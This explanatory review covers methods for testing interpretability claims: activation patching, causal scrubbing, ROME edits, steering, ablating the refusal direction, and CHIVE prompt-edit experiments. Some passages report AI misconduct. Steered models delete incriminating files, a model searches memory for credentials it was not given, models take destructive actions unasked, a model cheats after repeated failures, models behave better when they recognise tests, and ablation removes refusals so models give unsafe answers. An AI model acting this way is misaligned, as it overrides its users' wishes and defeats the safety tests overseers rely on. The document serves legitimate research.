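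Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The proposed explanation is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a hidden unit called L3, and then adds the third. Under this explanation, the input [1, 3, 5] gives an intermediate sum of 4 and an output of 9, while [4, 5, 6] gives an intermediate sum of 9. Replacing the 4 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second should give 9 + 5 = 14.

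The researchers then make the same swap in the network, copying L3's activation from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], which is called an interchange intervention. An output of 14 supports the explanation. If L3 instead held the sum of the second and third numbers, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12. A network of either kind adds perfectly, so checking its ordinary answers could not show which sum L3 holds.

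Over N swaps, the score is:

interchange accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's output after swap i = program's output after swap i]

The bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than the normalised effect, because the score is still 0 if the network moves towards the predicted answer without reaching it.

Networks often spread a piece of information across many neurons. Researchers therefore also swap activations along a single direction v of length 1:

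h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Patching along a direction v gives activation h_B the value that h_A has along v and leaves the rest of h_B unchanged. Distributed alignment search finds v by training it so that the patch produces the outputs that the explanation predicts.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether the differences an explanation treats as irrelevant really are. The researchers replace each activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. In the addition example, L3's activation for [1, 3, 5] should be interchangeable with its activation for [2, 2, 9], because the first two numbers add up to 4 in both. If the swap changes the output for [1, 3, 5] from 9, L3 must carry something besides the sum. But an explanation that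 treats no two inputs as equivalent permits no swaps and passes automatically, so passing is stronger evidence when the explanation permits many swaps.

### Dormant pathways

A patch along a trained direction can succeed even though the network never normally uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that outputs its input x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second would affect it only if it were not always zero.

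For an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for 5 they are (5, 0, 5). If a researcher patches from the second run into the first along a direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had found where the network stores its input. But the patch worked by adding part of the first unit's difference between the runs to the second unit, which was 0 in both. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

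They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name, both in the eighth layer's MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then copied the value along each direction from sentences with the names in the opposite order. A successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. Next, they removed the "disconnected" part of each direction, the part that has no effect on the MLP's output or, for the residual stream, on the name movers.

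| What the researchers copied | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

If the MLP were passing on the position, copying its entire activation should have worked at least roughly as well as copying one direction. Instead, it slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a patch along a trained direction can succeed even if the layer has learned nothing.

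Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues had called faithful. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the unit would also be an illusion.

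The figure of 1.8 arises because the remaining direction is shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define patches using directions of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' complaint but not their arithmetic. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small network, since rotating the axes swaps the roles of the two directions.

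The dispute about GPT-2 is mainly over what counts as success. Wu and colleagues read an interchange accuracy of about 4% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a falling logit difference can mean very little, since it halves when the probability of the right answer drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, even though the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer by itself, and three with this effect would flip it. On either view, the result is not evidence that the MLP normally carries the position. Researchers can guard against this mistaken inference by reporting interchange accuracy and comparing each direction with the whole component.

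### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often checked where a model stores information by editing the suspected location. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is used to find the layers where restoring clean activations lets the model recall a fact again. The ROME method then rewrites the fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. If the edit works in a layer identified by tracing, this seems to confirm the location.

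*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing results did not predict which layers were best to edit. Edits could succeed even in layers where tracing suggested the fact was not stored. To support a claim that a fact is stored in a particular layer, researchers would need to show that edits work better in that layer than elsewhere.

Dormant pathways may explain why ROME edits work. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing the layer's activations along a single direction. When they removed the part of each direction that the layer's output ignores, the edits stopped working, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact. They also trained directions that changed a model's answer about one fact to its answer about another. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions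 was trained on a single pair of facts and not tested on others, so it may only insert one particular answer.

Causal tracing may still be right about where information normally passes. Later layers respond to whatever reaches them, so an edit can insert a new answer at many points, including some the old answer never passed through. Edits that remove an ability, like those that blinded the CoinRun agent to buzzsaws, are less open to this objection.

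### Several explanations that pass

Even without dormant pathways, a patching test may not single out one explanation. In small networks that compute logical functions, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

In the indirect-object task, Asiaee restored between 3 and 13 heads of the GPT-2 circuit from the clean run and measured the average normalised effect. It was 0.964 with 3 heads and 0.972 with 13, so the score gives little reason to prefer one circuit to the other. The 3 heads were name movers, which act directly on the output. Restoring them brings back the answer but doesn't show how information normally reaches them. Corrupting earlier heads, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better test of that.

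The circuit can also depend on which examples researchers use to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits vary strongly with the chosen dataset and often fail on unfamiliar data. It proposes repeating the search on random subsets of the examples to see which results are stable. This would reveal a circuit that depends on a few examples, but not one that depends on a quirk of the whole dataset.

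The result of a causal abstraction test also depends on which mappings between the network and the program researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if researchers allow any mapping, however complicated, they can match almost any network to almost any program. They would then learn nothing about a network from the fact that it passed the test.

In the addition example, a network could pass the test without ever storing the sum of the first two numbers. Suppose it keeps all three numbers separate until its last step. A mapping could add the first two itself, replace their sum, 4, with 9, and convert the result back into three numbers, such as [6, 3, 5]. The network would then output 14, as the explanation predicts, even though the mapping did the intermediate addition. A simple mapping is enough for addition, and a more complicated one could do the same for harder steps.

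Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, note that Sutter and colleagues' argument relies on several assumptions, including a sufficiently powerful non-linear mapping. Most researchers use linear mappings, which limits what the mapping itself can compute but makes the test depend on the network storing its variables linearly. A fair control is to fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights and measure how well it scores.

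### Patches that create unnatural activations

Patching combines parts of two natural activations, but the combination may never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues prove this with an example. Suppose all of a network's natural activations for one class lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the origin.

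This result extends to other shapes of the region of natural activations. Some patch must produce an unnatural activation unless every combination of individually natural values is also natural. Among shapes without dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet that condition. The proof shows that some patches produce activations outside the natural range, but not that such patches are common or that the activations fall far outside it.

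The researchers tested three ways of altering activations in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and using a version of distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured how far the set of altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. In all three cases, this distance was greater than the distance between comparable sets of natural activations.

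Some of these departures are harmless. If a patch adds an unnatural part v to an activation h, and the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output is the same. A patch might also change a number's size but not its sign, when only the sign matters.

A patch can appear to succeed even when it misleads by producing activations that no natural input would. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU units that assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, giving totals of 0.25 and 0.5, while natural class B inputs give zero. No natural input activates the third unit. When the researchers added the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, the total rose to 0.5, matching one of the class A inputs, but all of it came from the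 third unit. The patch correctly shows that this difference can change the answer, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

Such a patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal below 1 never naturally produces a third class, C, but after the patch any signal above 0.75 does. A researcher who tested only signals of 0.75 or lower would have seen the expected answer every time.

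As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they train the mapping:

total loss = ε × (distance from a natural target) + usual loss

The target is the average of natural activations that have the values the patch is meant to produce, and ε sets the weight of the penalty for distance from that target. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In simulated data, the departure from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007 when training used the distance alone, and accuracy was above 99% either way. Mappings that stayed closer to natural activations also tended to work better on new classes.

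The researchers concede that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways, and that their penalty also discourages harmless departures. The penalty's target isn't always safe either. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural class A activations has a total of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A.

Nadaf's software instead checks patches afterwards. It flags a patch as suspicious if the patched activation is far from normal ones, relative to how much those usually vary, and the patch has a large effect. A flagged patch may still be valid, but the researcher has a reason to repeat the test in another way.

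### When a patching result is stable

The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling and the choice of test. Researchers often try a few thousand combinations of prompts and patches and report one average. They may also check the results as they go, stop when the results look convincing, or focus on cases that seem to fail. Each of these habits can make an ordinary margin of error misleading.

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, first requires researchers to state which prompts and which interventions their claim covers. The score is an average over both. If they fix the number of tests n in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1, a margin of ε with confidence 1 − δ requires at most:

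n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula gives 738 tests for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, but this confidence level doesn't hold if the researcher stops early because the results look good. To allow early stopping, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are ranges calculated throughout the experiment. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true average, however often the researcher checks the results.

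A version that accounts for how much the scores vary needs far fewer tests. For the 13-head GPT-2 circuit, it established a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, compared with 1,875 for a simpler version. Researchers who test likely failures more often can correct for this by weighting the results. If one kind of patch makes up 10% of the stated set but 40% of the tests, each of those tests gets a weight of one quarter. Researchers who test 100 heads and report the best one can account for that selection by dividing the allowed error rate by 100.

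Stating the interventions in advance matters because they can decide the result. Asiaee compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with simplified versions of it by swapping some hidden values between pictures in both. One simplified version kept only the 256 units, out of 512, whose activations varied most. It agreed with the original network in 99.0% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Calling this version "99% faithful" would be misleading without stating the 10% chance of swapping.

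The faithfulness score also depended on how disagreement was measured. When the chance of a swap was 20% or less, three measures of disagreement gave indistinguishable results. At 50%, one gave a faithfulness score of 0.674 and another gave 0.578, and their uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

Asiaee states explicitly that the method certifies an estimate, not an explanation. It can establish that a patch reliably restores 95% of a behaviour under stated conditions, but a patch that works through a dormant pathway could receive the same certificate.

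## Steering and ablating a direction

Patching copies an activation from one run into another, so it suits claims about a single sentence or fact. To test a claim about a general tendency, such as an agent heading for cheese or a model refusing harmful requests, researchers need an intervention they can apply to any input. They look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to the supposed cause. They then add or subtract it while the network runs (steering), or remove it altogether (directional ablation), and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

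### Finding and using a direction

The usual method is to average the activations on two sets of inputs, one with the property of interest and one without, and take the difference:

v = average activation with the property − average activation without it

Researchers can also train a probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction, or take the direction that a sparse autoencoder assigns to one of its features. Steering then replaces each activation h with

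h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the property. Ablation removes whatever h has along v, as Casademunt and colleagues did during fine-tuning.

An online post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, illustrates the first step with a network that has only two activations. They are (1, 3) when there is cheese in a maze and (0, 2) when there isn't, so their difference, v, is (1, 1). Subtracting v from (1, 3) gives (0, 2), the activations for a maze without cheese.

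Ablation instead turns both activations into (−1, 1), because it subtracts the part along v, which is (2, 2) for (1, 3) and (1, 1) for (0, 2). Later layers then receive the same activation for both mazes, but it is one that neither maze normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that ablation may not end at a meaningful point, and reports that it made one language model produce nonsense. In the maze example, adding (1, 1) after ablation would fix this, because that is the part along v that a maze without cheese normally has.

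### The cheese vector

The post is about a real agent, one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later described it more formally. In training, the agent, a mouse, was rewarded for reaching cheese that was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the fork in the route, predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

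For each maze, the researchers placed the mouse at its starting square and recorded the 32,768 activations in a layer halfway through the network, with and without the cheese. They subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese to get a cheese vector for that maze, then subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step. This reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square, but not necessarily when it is elsewhere, because the activations also depend on the mouse's position.

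Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Random numbers of similar size instead made its movements somewhat incoherent, so general damage does not explain the result. Adding the cheese vector had no effect. The researchers also made a vector for the top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

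A cheese vector from one maze usually did nothing in another, unless the cheese was in the same place or close to it. This suggests that the vector mainly encodes the presence of cheese at a certain location. It would also explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network had already detected the cheese. In the post's summary, the team says it modified the network's goals, but subtracting the vector could produce the same behavior by hiding the cheese from an agent that still pursued any cheese it detected. Hiding the cheese doesn't fully explain the results, though, because in some mazes the steered mouse moved differently from an unsteered mouse in the same maze without cheese.

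Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels in that layer tracked the cheese. Setting a single activation in one of them to a high value often drew the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it, much as the CoinRun agent had several ways of detecting buzzsaws.

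### The refusal direction

The best-known result in language models concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defined a direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but when the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token position, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

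Using both addition and ablation makes the evidence much stronger. Addition alone might have forced a refusal by a route the models never normally use. But ablation only removes the direction, so if it stops refusals, the models were probably relying on something along that direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies the claim that refusal has a single direction, since it found different directions for 11 types of refusal. Steering along any of them produced similar refusal rates, but the wording of the refusals depended on the direction. Ablating one direction built from all 11 types suppressed refusal broadly, so the types evidently share a large common component.

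Ablation can also change how a model declines without making it comply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) had a language model sort the responses of Gemma-2-9B into formal refusals ("I cannot..."), deflections that change the subject or framing, and neither. These are two of the results (% of responses):

| Prompts | Edit | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | None | 65 | 35 | 0 |
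| Self-referential | Ablation at layer 20 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Harmful | None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Ablation at layer 31 | 75 | 15 | 10 |

The ablated directions were only components of the refusal direction. On the self-referential prompts, formal refusals fell by 25 points, but deflections replaced 15 of those points. A researcher who counted only formal refusals would have overestimated how much the ablation increased compliance.

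### Suppressing evaluation awareness

AI developers now use steering to test whether a model behaves well in safety tests because it recognises them as tests. If so, suppressing its internal representation of being tested should make it misbehave more.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports such a test with 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for example one saying that the AI was undergoing testing through a simulated conversation and one saying that it was having a conversation with a user. The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every position in the text:

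| Test | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered (%) | Misaligned actions, unsteered (%) | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a chance to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80 | 0 | at most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100 | 0 | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the invented scenarios, most vectors produced misaligned actions in either none or 1–5% of responses. As a control, the researchers also steered along ten random features with the same length as the chosen ones. These produced no misaligned actions, in about 1,000 responses if each was run on every prompt. Chance could still explain one misaligned action in 100 responses, but it could not plausibly explain eight or nine. The control is weaker for the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length.

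The result only partly supports the explanation. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones without steering. An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the improvement over training came partly from evaluation awareness and partly from something else.

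In one steered response, the model deleted files that would have incriminated it. Without steering, it had refused to delete them and hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that awareness it doesn't write down can influence it. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about whether to delete the files, though the unsteered model usually writes such reasoning when it misbehaves. Anthropic points out that the steering may simply have made the model reason worse. The comparison with random features makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some directions may matter more to reasoning than others.

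Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar test on an early version of the model. This time Anthropic built the control vectors in the same way as the main ones, but from unrelated sentences, such as ones about a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, with no response scoring above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The steered model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

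The results have another possible explanation. Wondering whether a request is genuine may be part of how a model recognises attempts at misuse, in real use as well as in tests. Suppressing that suspicion would then remove a safeguard that normally works, and the steered model would be a poor guide to how the unsteered model behaves with real users. The system card for Opus 4.6 raised this possibility, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, replied that it should not be hard to test. One test would be to measure the same representations during real attempts at misuse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of internal coding work, compared with 7.6% of turns in its automated safety tests. This doesn't settle the question, because coding work seldom involves misuse.

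The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic says evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Control is not the same as normal use

The main objection to all this evidence is that a direction can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to separate claims that people often confuse. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can read refusal from that layer. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention affects refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes that researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that their intervention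 will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). Joshi, Mueller and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

For steering, there can be infinitely many of these. Let J be the matrix that records how strongly each output score responds to each activation. A small steering vector v changes the outputs by about αJv. If the later layers ignore some other vector w, then Jw = 0 and

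J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

so v + w steers just as well as v. Suppose the later layers of the two-number maze network use only the first number. Then (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −5) all have the same effect, although they point in very different directions. The activations themselves narrow this down, because they move along (1, 1) when cheese appears. But half of that movement has no effect on the output. To show that a network normally uses a direction, researchers therefore need to establish two things: that its activations vary along the direction in ordinary operation, and that the later layers respond to that variation. In the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, the second is true but not the first.

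Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this effect in two language models, using vectors for five traits such as formality and politeness. They added a random vector at right angles to each steering vector and compared the outputs. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.131 for Qwen2.5 3B.

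This confirms that steering does not depend on one exact vector, but it is weak evidence for rival explanations. The altered vector still contains all of the original, and a modest random addition should have little effect on any particular trait, which is why random directions make good controls.

In their second experiment, they extracted another vector for each trait using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The cosine similarity between each trait's two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by no more than about 0.25 on the same measure. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and d was 0.19.

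Similar effects mean little unless both vectors change the outputs substantially, since two vectors that do nothing also have similar effects. A principal component has no natural sign, so multiplying it by −1 gives an equally valid one. If these vectors had strong effects and arbitrary signs, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way. The agreement across all ten comparisons could mean that the signs happened to be right or that the effects were small. The argument from J doesn't depend on this experiment, though it is exact only when the network responds linearly.

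Braun (2025) provides firmer support in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. He used seven types of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

### Misleading labels and failed steering

Even a vector with a large, repeatable effect may not represent what its name suggests. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers, and added it to Google's Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong, so it seems to strengthen the model's existing preference. On a set of questions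 that a model mostly gets right, adding this vector would help correct answers more often than wrong ones, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a representation of correctness.

A vector can also combine several concepts. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias. They trained a sparse autoencoder on differences between activations from unsafe and safe responses, and found that the resulting "unsafe" vector included components related to refusing. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Anthropic acknowledges that its awareness vectors might also include some representation of ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the prompts it used nor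 the texts that activate the features are about good or bad conduct.

Steering also often fails. A vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. In Braun's study of 36 behaviours, steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the average difference. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not be close to any of them.

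When steering fails, the model may still represent the concept. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's final output step to the activations in earlier layers and checked whether it already gave the right next word. The more often it did, the better steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 groups of concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week, from layer 5 with 91% accuracy, but the model's own output step recovered none before layer 18. Although the information was present, it wasn't in a form that adding a vector could change, and steering at layer 13 had no effect.

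Billa's result is also a reason to be cautious when steering succeeds. Steering worked best when the vector itself, passed through the output step, favoured the target word. The vector may then be raising that word's score directly, rather than through the steps that normally lead the model to choose it.

### Evidence that a model uses the direction

Steering is still useful despite this objection, because researchers can add tests that a direction that merely controls behaviour would probably fail. They can remove the direction as well as add it, keep the change within the range that ordinary inputs produce, and vary its strength to see whether the behaviour changes with it. They can also check that unrelated behaviours stay the same and that the effect holds in new situations, though few studies run all of these tests.

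The refusal direction passes both the adding and the removing test in several models. The evidence for its specificity is weaker, because later researchers found that it also affects the wording of refusals. The cheese vector works only when subtracted, and only for cheese in roughly the same place, so it supports a narrower claim about how the network registers cheese at a location.

Mini and colleagues also tested that narrower claim with natural values, by replacing the activations in the 11 cheese-tracking channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter mainly because they carry the cheese's location, the replacement should have little effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the location matched and in 40% when it didn't. The changes in the matched cases show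 that the channels also carry something else that affects the mouse's route. Each channel's values came from a real maze, so this test avoids unnatural strengths, although their combination with the rest of the network's activations may still be unusual.

Researchers can also measure the direction in runs they haven't steered. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5's awareness features, using 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activations predicted misbehaviour weakly, though better than chance. The prediction was weaker still when the researchers used activations from the prompts alone, which the response could not have influenced. The features therefore probably play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they account for little of the variation between responses.

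The Mythos Preview card combines steering with such a check in a study of emotion-related representations. The researchers studied destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked the model to delete. They took real transcripts from internal use, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an earlier version of the model continue. They built emotion vectors from activations on stories about characters feeling each emotion, and personality trait vectors from responses in which models played different characters.

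Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist". Anthropic found the emotion results somewhat unexpected, and suggests that negative emotions prompt the model to stop and think, just as they can make people ruminate.

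The researchers also found that, in unsteered runs, the positive emotion vectors were on average more active, and the negative and careful ones less active, just before destructive actions than before harmless deliberation in otherwise similar transcripts. This addresses the objection by showing that the activations vary without steering in the direction the steering results predict, though the natural differences may be too small to matter. The card reports each effect as the difference between steering towards a vector and steering away from it, so readers can't tell whether both directions work or how the effect changes with steering strength.

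In other tests described in the card, a representation of desperation grew as the model repeatedly failed a task, then dropped once the model cheated, so we can't conclude that negative emotion vectors generally make the model safer.

The strength of steering matters particularly for features that are active during a forbidden act. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When the researchers strongly amplified this feature, the model searched much less, and in many such experiments it explicitly refused to continue. Anthropic found that features of this kind can promote an act in some contexts and inhibit it in others, perhaps because a strong enough signal makes the model notice that it is breaking a rule. The effect of strong amplification therefore doesn't show what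 the feature does at its normal strength, even when the model's output remains coherent.

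## Predicting what an edit will do

Patching and steering test a claim by changing the network. Many explanations come instead from tools that only read activations, or from the model itself. To test such an explanation, researchers can give it to an observer, ask the observer to predict what the model will do after a particular edit to its prompt, and then make the edit and check the prediction.

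### Scoring an explanation by what it helps people predict

An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on edited inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines this for language models. A person reads an input, the model's output and its explanation, then infers the output for a new input, unless the explanation gives no basis for an inference. A good explanation should apply to inputs the person hasn't seen and lead to correct inferences about them. Someone who believed the invented loan agent's stated reason would wrongly predict that a higher income prevents most refusals.

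Observers can often guess an edit's effect correctly without any explanation, so an explanation has to improve on those guesses. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor first guesses from the original input, the model's answer and the edited input, then guesses again after also seeing the explanation. The explanation is credited only with the improvement between the two guesses.

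Accuracy can mislead when few edits change the behaviour. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, point out that if a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, a predictor that always answers "no change" is right 95% of the time. They therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall rates. Another remedy is AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen edit that changes the behaviour than to a randomly chosen edit that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a predictor that gives every effective edit a 20% chance of changing the behaviour and every ineffective one 10% has an AUROC of 1, even though a 50% cut-off would turn all its predictions into "no change".

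### CHIVE

Most tests of this kind have used planted hints, so the researchers already knew the likely cause. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses language models to find odd behaviour and run the experiments:

1. Sample: the model under study responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
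2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. Investigate: an agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the model responds 30 more times and another language model applies the same yes-or-no question.
4. Verify: a separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the evaluation, the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10.

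Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects and don't assume the resulting explanations are correct, because a language model wrote them and many probably miss something. From each investigation they take up to four claims of the form "this edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and discard claims in between.

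The gap between the thresholds allows for sampling error. With 30 responses to each version, two standard errors can be as much as 26 points, so a measured change of 30 points would not be enough to tell whether the claim was true. Even when the measured change is only 15 points, the real one could occasionally be more than 30. The researchers therefore had an agent repeat the edits, and kept the roughly 90% of claims whose results it could reproduce. The false claims are not easy to spot, because each comes from a hypothesis that the investigating agent thought worth testing.

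### The random-number function

The example of Gemma misreading a piece of code came from CHIVE. The code contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma traced these steps correctly but then usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming both parameters almost eliminated the error, and the agent's other edits tested what it was about the names that mattered:

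| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range (%) |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87 |
| "a" and "b" | 3 |
| "a" and "min" | 17 |
| "max" and "offset" | 7 |
| "multiplier" and "offset" | 10 |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57 |
| Original names, function shown without the other code | 93 |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73 |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43 |

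Neither name has much effect by itself. Together they produce far more errors than the sum of their separate effects, so this is an interaction like the one in Kimi's funding email. The result for "upper" and "lower" suggests that the cause is the idea of a range rather than the exact words. Showing the function alone is a control edit that rules out the surrounding code as the cause.

The last row shows why the researchers were right not to trust the written explanations. The agent had considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful. It listed this idea as refuted because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But the request halved the error rate, a fall of about 43 points, which is too large to count as false under CHIVE's own thresholds. The request may just have made Gemma check its arithmetic, so this edit neither supports nor refutes the idea.

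### Tools that read activations

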